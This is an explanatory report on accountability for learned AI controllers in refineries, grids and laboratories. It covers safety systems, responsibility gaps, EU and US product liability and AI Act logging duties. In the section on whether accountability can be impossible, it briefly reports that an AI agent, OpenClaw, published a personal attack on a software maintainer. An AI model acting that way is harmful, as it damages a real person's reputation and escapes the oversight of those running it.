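In the hypothetical distillation column, the relief valve lifts at 6 bar and the controller acts once a minute. Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar a minute and keeps rising for three minutes after the fallback cuts the steam. The fallback then has to take over at 5.6 bar, which allows another minute before the next check. But engineers verified the envelope against a model of the column in which the condenser was clean. If a partly blocked condenser lets the pressure rise by 0.2 bar a minute, a switch at 5.6 bar comes too late, because the pressure would be heading for 6.4 bar.

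Fallbacks also reduce performance. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the AI can operate only within the region certified for the fallback. Safety filters, which correct the AI's actions with online optimisation, avoid that restriction but can make the commands chatter. According to TR 5469, crude limits can lead a learned controller to do little more than imitate its limiter.

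Some sites have no good fallback. Without the AI, the operators at Yokkaichi would presumably have to return to manual control, and they may be out of practice after four years of automatic operation.

### Harm inside the limits

An SIS can fail to detect slow damage. Suppose a pipe can withstand 20,000 temperature swings of a certain size. A controller that causes two a day will wear it out in 27 years, and one that causes 20 a day will do so in under three, without any single swing crossing a threshold that would trigger the SIS. If the only loss is the pipe, the damage may also fall outside functional safety, which according to TR 5469 covers damage to equipment only in some cases.

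A safety instrumented system (SIS) can protect against unforeseen states if they show up in something it measures. A high-pressure trip, for example, works even when nobody anticipated the cause of the pressure. It does not respond to a dangerous combination of individually normal readings, or to a hot spot with no thermometer. An SIS that relied on the thermometer the Mitsui operator was watching, near the cooling coil, would have missed the rising temperature above the coil.

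Sharing a sensor between the controller and the SIS is dangerous because one fault can both cause a demand and prevent the SIS from responding to it. Suppose the controller's thermometer starts reading low 0.02 times a year, and each time the controller overheats the column. If the SIS has its own thermometer and a PFD of 0.005, there are 0.0001 accidents a year. If it shares the faulty one, it does not detect the overheating, and the rate is 0.02, which is 200 times higher. IEC forbids such sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Software can fail in the same way. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry was a fault common to every copy of a program and the established defence was to use different designs. A learned monitor trained on the same data as the controller might well share its blind spots.

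Several controllers can each stay within their own limits and still create a hazard together. The IEC tells designers to look for states that are safe individually but hazardous in combination, such as several units venting to one flare at once. Independent trips would rarely coincide, but five units running the same learned controller could all trip in the same hour after a bad update.

The Spanish blackout shows the same problem on a grid. Disconnecting put each generator in the safe state its own protection was designed to reach, but it also raised the voltage for the generators still connected. A grid has no equivalent of closing the steam valve, because cutting off a line moves its load onto other lines and cutting off customers harms them.

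In a laboratory, the safe response can change from one step to the next. Stopping everything is fine while a robot is weighing powder. Once the reagents are mixed and giving off heat, the robot should stop adding material but keep the cooling and stirring on. Holding every valve in place at that point can be just as bad as stopping everything if the cooling was about to increase. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance. This is practical for a fixed procedure, but an AI that invents its own would need exit states for steps nobody has seen yet.

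### Could better hazard analysis close the gaps?

Defenders of the envelope can answer that these are all failures of hazard analysis. The site can count temperature swings, fit a second thermometer, limit combinations of readings and study the flare for the whole site. None of this requires knowing why the controller acted. An explanation of a single action would not have revealed the shared thermometer anyway. Shell already knew about the backflow hazard at Monaca, but the plant lacked working safeguards.

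An explanation is mostly unnecessary if an independent safety system limits the controller. Analysts can make the controller's reasons irrelevant by assuming that it may send any permitted output at any time and checking that the plant survives. For two valves, they would have to check four combinations of fully open and fully closed, plus their timing. For 20 setpoints, there are about a million combinations of extremes, and limits tight enough to make all of them safe might leave the controller little room to save anything. Analysts then have to concentrate on what the controller is likely to do, which they can learn from simulations and explanation methods, but the results of either may be out of date after retraining.

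### Preventing accidents, learning from them and assigning fault

An independent safety system can provide most of the protection against a hazard that develops fast, if a sensor can detect it and the process has a known safe state. Many of the worst hazards in refineries and chemical plants are of this kind. For these hazards, requiring separate sensors and regular tests is more important than requiring explanations.

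The envelope is much less useful for learning. With a PFD of 0.005, 199 demands in 200 end in a safe shutdown, so nearly all the evidence about how the controller gets into trouble comes from events in which nobody was hurt. The SIS can record that the pressure reached 6 bar and the valve closed. The site could then lower the steam limit, which may prevent a repeat, though it would reduce output somewhat. But if the cause was a thermometer reading 2 °C low, that fault remains, and the controller may next misjudge something the steam limit doesn't cover. TR 5469 recommends a documented evaluation of how interpretable a model is, partly because it helps in analysing failures afterwards. It adds that explainable AI helps with this analysis when there is a record of the inputs.

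The safety envelope's records are sometimes enough to establish fault. Test records and bypass logs can show that a site skipped the annual valve test or switched off an alarm, and an investigator can tell that this was wrong without examining the neural network. But if a pipe cracks after three years of permitted temperature swings, the same records show only that every barrier worked. The investigator then has to find out who chose the limits and the reward, whether anyone noticed the swings, and what the controller was responding to when it caused them.

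## Who answers for harm when nobody can say why the controller acted?

Suppose that when the relief valve on the hypothetical distillation column lifted at 03:17, the escaping vapour caught fire. The fire burned a neighbour, destroyed the neighbour's car and wrecked the column. Investigators know that a thermometer read 2 °C low, that the condenser was partly blocked and that the controller barely reacted to rising pressure. They can't tell whether it ignored the pressure because of the reward or because the training simulator had no blocked condensers. At least five parties could have done something differently:

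| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The readings and setpoints on the screen | Stopped the controller after 03:10 |
| Site owner | The maintenance history of the condenser and thermometer | Cleaned the condenser, tightened the limits or not used the AI |
| Integrator | How it built the training simulator and connected the signals | Simulated blocked condensers, compared the two thermometers |
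| Control-system vendor | How its system passes on and logs setpoints | Offered stricter limits and better logs |
| Model developer | The reward and the test results | Penalised high pressure earlier, tested more upsets |

One company may fill several of these roles, as Yokogawa did at Yokkaichi. In this case, the knowledge that could have prevented the accident was split between the site owner and the integrator. The site owner could have found out that the condenser was blocked, but probably didn't know that the simulator assumed a clean one. The integrator knew about that assumption but not about the blockage.

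### Does the operator deserve the blame?

People are usually responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so the operator answers for how it is used and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break this arrangement, because neither party can predict them well enough to be in control. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly answer for some of the harm they do.

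Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast or handles too many variables, and gave the computer controlling a nuclear power plant as an example. Even the column's controller, which acts only once a minute, acts 720 times in a 12-hour shift, and each action may depend on two hours of readings. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, or about one a week. An operator who managed to check every action, recognised 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly objected to 1% of the others would raise about 100 mistaken objections for every dangerous action. The site owner would soon ask for fewer objections. A stop button therefore gives this operator little real control. Liu and Xu (2025) similarly hold in *Human-controllable AI* that human control is meaningful only if people can understand the system and intervene effectively.

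But the operator didn't need to understand the controller to see the pressure heading for 6 bar. Some blame would be fair if the operator had been trained to cut the steam and ignored an alarm at 03:12, but not if the only warning was an unusual setpoint among hundreds of others.

### Does anyone else?

Matthias excused the manufacturer too, using the example of a lift that keeps learning from the traffic in its building. That argument is weaker for a controller whose training ended before it was installed, because the developer can test the exact version it sells on a thousand simulated condenser faults. Matthias objected that a good statistical record doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but nobody can guarantee that about a valve either, and engineers still answer for how they chose and tested it. Society also sometimes has a simpler alternative. On many columns, the site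 owner could have used a conventional controller and paid more for steam, so the owner chose to take the risk.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. Other critics think there are too many responsible parties rather than too few. Their view fits the table above, where each party may have neglected something, but fits less well if all five took reasonable care and the accident still happened.

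Some philosophers find it acceptable that nobody is to blame for some accidents. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this view assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which exists for bridges but not yet for AI. Process plants are somewhere in between, because engineers have detailed standards for the safety system around the controller but agree much less on how to design the controller's reward function or how many process upsets to simulate.

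Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one in culpability, where everyone has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability arises when the operator cannot explain to the neighbour why the steam went up, and one in public accountability when a public body, such as a state-owned grid company, cannot explain itself to citizens. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, exists before anything goes wrong, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or can't fulfil it. On the column, the integrator may have thought condenser faults were the site's concern, while the site's engineers assumed the simulator covered them.

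An explanation of the controller's action would help with the moral and public accountability gaps. It would help less with the fourth gap, which someone could have closed beforehand by asking who was responsible for the condenser. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large organisations can produce such gaps even without a learning machine, because many people each contribute a little.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option wrongs someone. That might apply to a grid controller that has to cut off one of two districts to save the rest, but it doesn't apply to a controller that overheats a column while trying to save steam.

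### Why the operator may get the blame anyway

Even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves the blame, somebody may still get it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists the control-room operators at Three Mile Island, Air France pilots and the safety driver in the Uber crash as examples.

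Responsibility in the Uber case is mixed. The driver was looking at her phone, but Uber had chosen to delay the car's braking and to rely on one person as the backup.

Opacity makes this kind of blame more likely because an operator's inaction is much easier to show than a developer's mistake. On the column, the log would record seven minutes in which a named operator did nothing. An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, so the operator is unlikely to pay the neighbour's damages. The operator is more likely to lose a job or a reputation, or face prosecution.

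### Can accountability be impossible?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system "regardless of effort". They started with 15 papers, then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project, 13 with technical experts, 7 with legal experts and 7 with people who study AI's social side. They sorted the obstacles to accountability into 20 themes. They then applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had published a personal attack on a software maintainer, and found 17 of the 20 themes there.

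Two of the themes describe the column's operator well. In "synchronic overload", a system is too fast or too complex for people to oversee. In "nominal responsibility", a person is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. The evidence for nominal responsibility is limited. Only three passages in the papers and three in the interviews mention it, compared with 25 and 23 for responsibility spread across an organisation. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed AI professionals, not control-room staff, who might have had more to say about it.

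Nguyen and colleagues also limit their claim of impossibility. They mean that no effort will succeed while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same, and they accept that changing it may help. A plant is easier to change than OpenClaw, where the person running the agent stayed unidentified for over a week. A refinery's owner is known, and can give the operator more authority, slow the controller down or decide in advance who answers for the simulator.

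Such changes cost money, and liability gives companies a reason to pay for them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that the component that chose the action bears none of the consequences, which fall on people and organisations. Liability can therefore affect the action only through what those organisations do beforehand, such as limiting the system's authority and keeping evidence.

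### Why opacity hurts the claimant

In an ordinary negligence claim, an injured neighbour has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts in some countries require each point to be more likely than not, while others require greater certainty.

An opaque controller makes both points hard to prove. To show carelessness, the neighbour has to identify a decision that a careful company would have made differently. To show causation, the neighbour has to prove that the better decision would have prevented the fire. Suppose the experts agree that either the developer's reward or the integrator's simulator led the controller to ignore the pressure, and consider the two equally likely. The neighbour can't show that either company more likely than not caused the fire, even though one of them did. Some legal systems have special rules for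 such cases, but a claimant can't count on them.

The neighbour also lacks the evidence, because the site owner has the historian data and the developer has the weights and training settings. The neighbour doesn't have the money to retrain the controller a dozen times either.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes much of this burden. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and the directive's recitals (its introductory notes), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), confirm that this includes AI systems. Under the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop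 unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm this causes, so Matthias's excuse for the manufacturer does not apply.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A controller installed in 2024 could still come under the new rules, because an update or continuous learning that substantially modifies a product counts as putting a new one into service. Member states had to pass national laws by 9 December, and not all met that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before it, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, a claimant there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

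If the developer sold the controller under its own name, the neighbour can claim from the developer for the burns and the car without establishing whether the reward or the simulator was at fault, because an unsafe controller is defective either way. If another company's defective component contributed, each company may be liable for the whole amount, and they can settle their shares later.

The neighbour still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but gets help with both. Once the neighbour has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This can include new documents compiled from existing evidence, and the court may require them to be easy to understand. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. If the developer doesn't disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the controller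 was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as by lacking legally required logging functions, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Adding heat while the pressure rises may look just as obvious, but the developer could reply that the controller responded sensibly to a faulty thermometer.

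The provision most relevant to opacity applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. The neighbour then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and the court will presume it. According to the recitals, a claimant need not explain an AI system's inner workings to qualify. The rerun in which higher pressure hardly changed the steam setpoint would be useful evidence. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the altered inputs were physically unrealistic. The directive doesn't define "likely", so courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

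The developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence would probably fail here, since engineers have long known that condensers get blocked. The developer might also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but that argument fails if the cause was software still under its control, such as an update.

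The developer also can't reduce what it owes the neighbour by pointing to the operator's seven minutes of inaction, because under the directive another person's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. This removes one financial reason to shift blame onto the operator. The rule gives less protection if the operator is the one who was burned, because a court may reduce an injured person's compensation for their own fault.

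**The site owner's liability.** A company that only uses a controller is not liable under the directive, so the neighbour would have to sue the site owner under national law. Some countries impose liability without fault for certain dangerous activities, and elsewhere the neighbour may have to prove negligence. The directive also doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so a neighbour who sues only the developer needs national rules to get the site owner's historian data. However, a site owner that develops a controller for its own use counts as its manufacturer under the directive.

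Under the directive, the site owner gets nothing for the column or the lost production, however defective the controller was, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. If the neighbour is a plumber, a van also used for family trips is covered, but a workshop machine used only for work is not.

### The directive that was withdrawn

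In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as a negligence claim against the site owner. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, having cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

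*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. After a plant accident, the Act can help establish what a company should have done, but it doesn't replace the withdrawn rules on proving causation.

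### The same accident in the United States

American liability law varies by state. In a negligence claim, the neighbour would have to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the burns. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, if such accidents don't normally happen without it and the defendant controlled the equipment. The second condition is difficult to meet here because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, the traditional assumption that one party has exclusive control hardly fits a system that manufacturers, programmers and users all influence.

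The neighbour could also bring a product liability claim. In many US states, courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. For the column, an expert might retrain the controller with an earlier pressure penalty and show that it backs off in time. This evidence is powerful but expensive to produce, and the EU directive does not generally require proof of an alternative design. American courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is a product, so the neighbour might have a stronger claim if the controller came as part of a physical control system.

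The neighbour would have some advantages over a European claimant. Pre-trial discovery is broad and can reach companies that are not being sued, so the neighbour could demand the historian data as well as the weights. But many states let a jury divide fault by percentage and limit what at least some defendants pay to their own share. If the jury put 30% of the fault on the operator's inaction, the developer might owe only the remaining 70%, so it would have good reason to emphasise those seven minutes. The operator's employer would usually be liable for the 30%.

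The site owner is better placed in the United States than in Europe, at least on paper. American product liability can cover business property, although most states exclude purely financial losses and damage to the defective product itself. The owner could therefore try to recover the value of the column by arguing that the controller was a separate product, but probably could not recover the lost production. In practice, the owner's contract with the vendor may rule out much of the claim.

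Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable, but their concern is misuse of these models, especially in cyberattacks.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can largely decide among themselves who bears a loss. Industrial supply contracts often cap the vendor's liability and exclude lost production. They may also include an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse another for claims by outsiders. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but the companies can still agree on which of them ends up paying.

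Suppose the column costs €4 million to rebuild, lost production comes to €10 million and the neighbour is owed €1 million. The developer's contract with the site owner caps its liability to the owner at €500,000. If the neighbour collects from the developer and the owner collects up to the cap, the developer pays €1.5 million and the owner bears €13.5 million. If the owner has also promised to indemnify the developer for the neighbour's claim, the developer pays €500,000 in the end and the owner bears €14.5 million. The neighbour gets €1 million in both cases, as long as the developer is solvent.

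Contracts for learned plant controllers are rarely public, so it is hard to know how common such terms are. The public examples come from other uses of AI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. OpenClaw comes with a standard open-source licence that disclaims liability throughout the chain of developers and users. A refinery has more bargaining power than someone who downloads free software, and may get better terms. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software company whose software it builds into a product.

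In the second version of the example, the developer pays about 3% of the €15 million, although it was the only party that could have changed the reward. The site owner bears nearly all of the loss and can't read the weights. This split can still make sense if the owner controls most of the risk through maintenance, limits and staffing, or can insure it more cheaply. But an owner who accepts these terms without a right to the weights or to a supervised replay may be unable to show that the developer owes even the €500,000.

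## Which AI controllers do the EU's AI and machinery laws cover, and what must be recorded?

Under the new product liability rules, a court presumes that a controller was defective if it lacked logging functions that the law required. Two EU laws, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), might require them. Both focus on AI that protects people or could endanger them, so a learned controller that saves steam in an oil refinery probably falls under neither.

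Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in power grids and gas plants. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment.

### The test for infrastructure

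The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, add that the site owner must be a critical entity, designated by its government under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same AI system is outside the rules if a company without this designation uses it.

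This is awkward for vendors because they have to classify a system before they sell it, but a designated site owner need not reveal its status. The Commission suggests that the owner can ask for a compliant system in the purchase contract without saying why, and that vendors can choose to build to the high-risk standard anyway.

Gas supply on the list includes producing, refining, treating and storing natural gas, but a footnote in the draft excludes the oil sector, including refineries. Electricity covers generation, networks and storage, but not hydrogen or the nuclear parts of a nuclear power plant. The list does not include chemical plants or laboratories.

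Under the draft's infrastructure chapter, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. It may watch for dangerous situations, detect maintenance needs that would become dangerous if ignored, prevent or limit physical harm, or supervise another system that does any of these. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not count. The European Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A site with a good safety instrumented system (SIS) could therefore argue that its AI controller is not a safety component, and that the Act's logging duties don't apply, even to the near misses the site could learn most from.

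A system can still be classed as high-risk under the Act when a person makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with minor roles, such as converting documents or preparing material for someone else's assessment, but recommending a specific action goes beyond preparation. If Evonik's advisory system were a safety component in a listed sector, it would not be exempt merely because the operator can refuse its advice. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to have little effect on infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant plays more than a minor role.

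A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before the sale, but one that decides its controller isn't a safety component does not seem to have to. An investigator may therefore find no record of why the provider did not apply the rules to its controller.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. Consultation on a draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which covers only the draft. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that even final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

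### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the Act two months after the draft came out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, was partly a response to complaints that the definition of "safety component" was unclear and too broad. The definition has always had two halves:

safety component = has a safety function, or endangers health and safety if it fails

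The amendment narrows the first half, so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under a new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component. But under Article 6(1b), such a system still counts as one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

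Whether the law covers an AI controller depends almost entirely on that last rule, which leaves open whether to assume that the SIS works. Suppose a malfunctioning controller drives the pressure up, and the SIS fails on one demand in 200, as in the earlier example. A vendor could reasonably argue that the malfunction would not endanger anyone, because the plant nearly always shuts down safely. A regulator could reply that engineers assess a hazard before they count the protection against it, and that one fire in 200 malfunctions is a danger. Under the draft guidelines, providers should take backup systems into account, which supports the vendor's argument.

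The draft also fits poorly with Article 6(1b) in another way. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's summary, reports that the Commission recognises that a system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of the consequences if it fails. However, the infrastructure chapter treats a system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of the listed protective functions, which leaves little room for an optimiser that has no protective function but could do harm. The amended Act prevails over guidelines, so a provider that relies on the draft's wording alone is taking a risk.

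Article 6(1b) mentions "health and safety" but omits the definition's words "of persons or property". It is therefore unclear whether an optimiser counts if its failure could wreck a column but not hurt anyone.

The provider determines a system's intended purpose, but the system's instructions, technical documentation and sales material also count under the Act. A vendor that advertises a steam optimiser as keeping the plant "within safe limits" may therefore have given it a safety function.

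A site owner can also change the optimiser's purpose after buying it, for example by relying on it to keep a column in a gas plant below its pressure limit. Under Article 25, this can make the owner the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A vendor could do this with one sentence in the manual, leaving the owner responsible for a network it has no means of documenting.

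**When the duties begin.** The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

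Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

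This is hard to apply to learned controllers. Vendors usually train a separate policy for each plant, and the regulation doesn't settle whether the "model" is the product or the trained policy. It is also unclear when retraining counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, but an exempt controller never had such an assessment. A vendor would argue that routine retraining doesn't change the design, but that would be hard to argue for retraining with a new reward that allows higher pressure.

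### A column optimiser at a refinery

Suppose the hypothetical column with the faulty thermometer is in a European oil refinery. Oil refining is not one of the sectors listed in Annex III, so the controller would not be high-risk under that annex, even if the refinery is a critical entity or a failure of the controller could kill someone.

The column is also a pressure vessel, so the product route to high-risk status is relevant too. EU law treats relief valves, pressure switches and similar devices that keep pressure equipment within its limits as safety accessories, and they generally need an outside assessment. A learned system inside one of these devices could be high-risk from August 2028. The optimiser is separate software that sends setpoints through the DCS, and the vessel was complete without it, so it is very probably not high-risk. In that case, the AI Act does not require anyone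 to log that it raised the steam at 03:10, or why.

The answer is less certain if the same column is in a natural gas treatment plant that belongs to a critical entity. In that case the sector qualifies, as it would for a plant like Fadhili. A provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the job among several agents, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve one purpose as a single system.

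The remaining question is whether the optimiser is a safety component. Its purpose is to save steam, so it has no safety function, and the answer depends on what happens if it fails. In the Commission's examples, a maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk, because it controls no safety functions and the existing safety systems stay independent. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, partly because it affects the traffic itself, whereas a tool that only analyses traffic flow is not. The optimiser has independent safety systems behind it, like the pipeline tool, but it acts on the process, like the traffic light system. Under the draft, the provider could probably classify it as not high-risk. However, a court applying Article 6(1b) could disagree if a simulation showed that a wrong steam setpoint would overwhelm the relief valve.

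### An anomaly detector on a power grid

An anomaly detector compares readings from the grid with normal patterns and alerts an operator to anything unusual. It isn't an AI controller, but the Commission uses it for several of its electricity examples. If a designated grid company uses the detector, two of the three conditions are met, and the remaining one is whether the detector is a safety component. The European Commission classifies three versions:

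| What the detector is for | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | None given |
| Warning the control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several; a false warning causes no outage |
| Flagging anomalies for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the information behind a decision |

The same anomaly detector could fit all three descriptions. An operator who checks an anomaly on a live grid is usually making a decision about load or stability. The provider can therefore influence the detector's classification a good deal by how it describes the detector's purpose.

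The reason given for the second version is also incomplete. A false warning causes no outage, but operators who rely on a detector may stop looking for problems themselves, and then a missed warning matters. The draft's own general list includes AI that detects abnormal behaviour which could lead directly to physical harm. A provider would be wise to treat a detector as high-risk if it supports decisions during operation, but has a strong case for not doing so if the detector analyses last month's data for planning.

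None of the electricity examples is a learned system that operates the grid. A controller that switches lines to relieve overloads, like the decision tree and neural network tested on a simulated grid, seems to fit the draft's description of AI that limits harm by adjusting how the infrastructure works. Such a controller would probably be high-risk if a critical entity used it.

### A robot in a laboratory

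Laboratories are not in Annex III, so a laboratory robot can be high-risk only through the product route. A robot arm is a machine, so the next step is to check whether its AI has a safety function. A learned vision system that stops the arm when a hand comes near has one, but a planner that chooses which sample to test next does not. The planner's failure might still endanger someone if it also chooses the reagents.

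To be high-risk under the AI Act, the vision system must also belong to a product that needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase, and it is unclear whether it covers a network whose training ended before the sale. If such a network is covered, the vision system is high-risk.

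Until July 2026, the Act's own duties would have applied. The European Union has since moved machinery to a different section of Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on logs, transparency, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting. That list of rules omits Article 26, which contains the site owner's duties. A laboratory whose robot can keep excellent logs could therefore have no duty under these rules to preserve them.

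Research laboratories may be outside both laws. The AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Neither exemption would cover a standard robot that tests fuel samples at a refinery.

A planner bought separately from another company is harder to classify. It might well be dangerous if it fails, but it is probably not a component of the robot, and no entry in Annex III covers it. A dangerous system is high-risk under the Act only if one of the two routes applies.

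### What a covered site must record

If the gas-plant optimiser is high-risk, Article 12 requires it to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the site owner monitor it.

The Act doesn't specify which events must be logged. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where they include the input data that led to a match. The optimiser's provider could log each setpoint, alarm and disengagement, omit the readings behind them, and argue that this is enough. An investigator could not replay the controller's behaviour from such a log. Technical standards may eventually require more, but the Act does not mention stored weights, random seeds or the contents of a controller's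 memory.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the site owner to keep the logs each controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A vendor that hosts the model may therefore hold most of the useful logs. Six months is long enough for a sudden accident if someone secures the logs afterwards, but too short for slow damage. The pipe in the earlier example cracked after 20,000 temperature swings at 20 a day, and six months of logs would cover only about the last 3,700.

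Storage is too cheap to be the reason for so short a minimum. A controller that acts once a minute acts about 263,000 times in six months. If it reads 200 values each time, at 8 bytes each, all its inputs take up about 420 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick.

The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. The documentation must describe the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise, so it should show whether the reward penalised high pressure only above 5.5 bar. It also covers training data and tests, which might show that nobody simulated a blocked condenser. The documentation is for the authorities, though, and the site owner has no general right to it.

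**Interpretable output.** Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the site owner to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its known risks, how to collect and read the logs and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. "Where applicable" suggests that a provider may sell a system with no such features. For example, an operator must be able to understand that an output of "11.2" is a steam setpoint in tonnes per hour and know when to distrust it. The provider probably does not also have to enable the operator to find out why the controller chose 11.2 rather than 10.3.

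**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it in a safe state and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Under Article 26, the site owner must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule helps an operator who is responsible on paper but isn't allowed to intervene, though it helps less if the operator would have to judge 720 actions in a shift. The site owner must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and tell workers about it before using it at their workplace.

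### Three exceptions for infrastructure

Article 86 of the Act gives people significantly affected by decisions involving some high-risk systems the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it excludes infrastructure. The exclusion matters most on grids, where a household whose power was cut off by a learned controller to protect the rest of the network might otherwise have asked why its district was chosen. The neighbour burned in the column fire would probably have gained nothing from Article 86 even without the exclusion, because nobody had made a decision about them.

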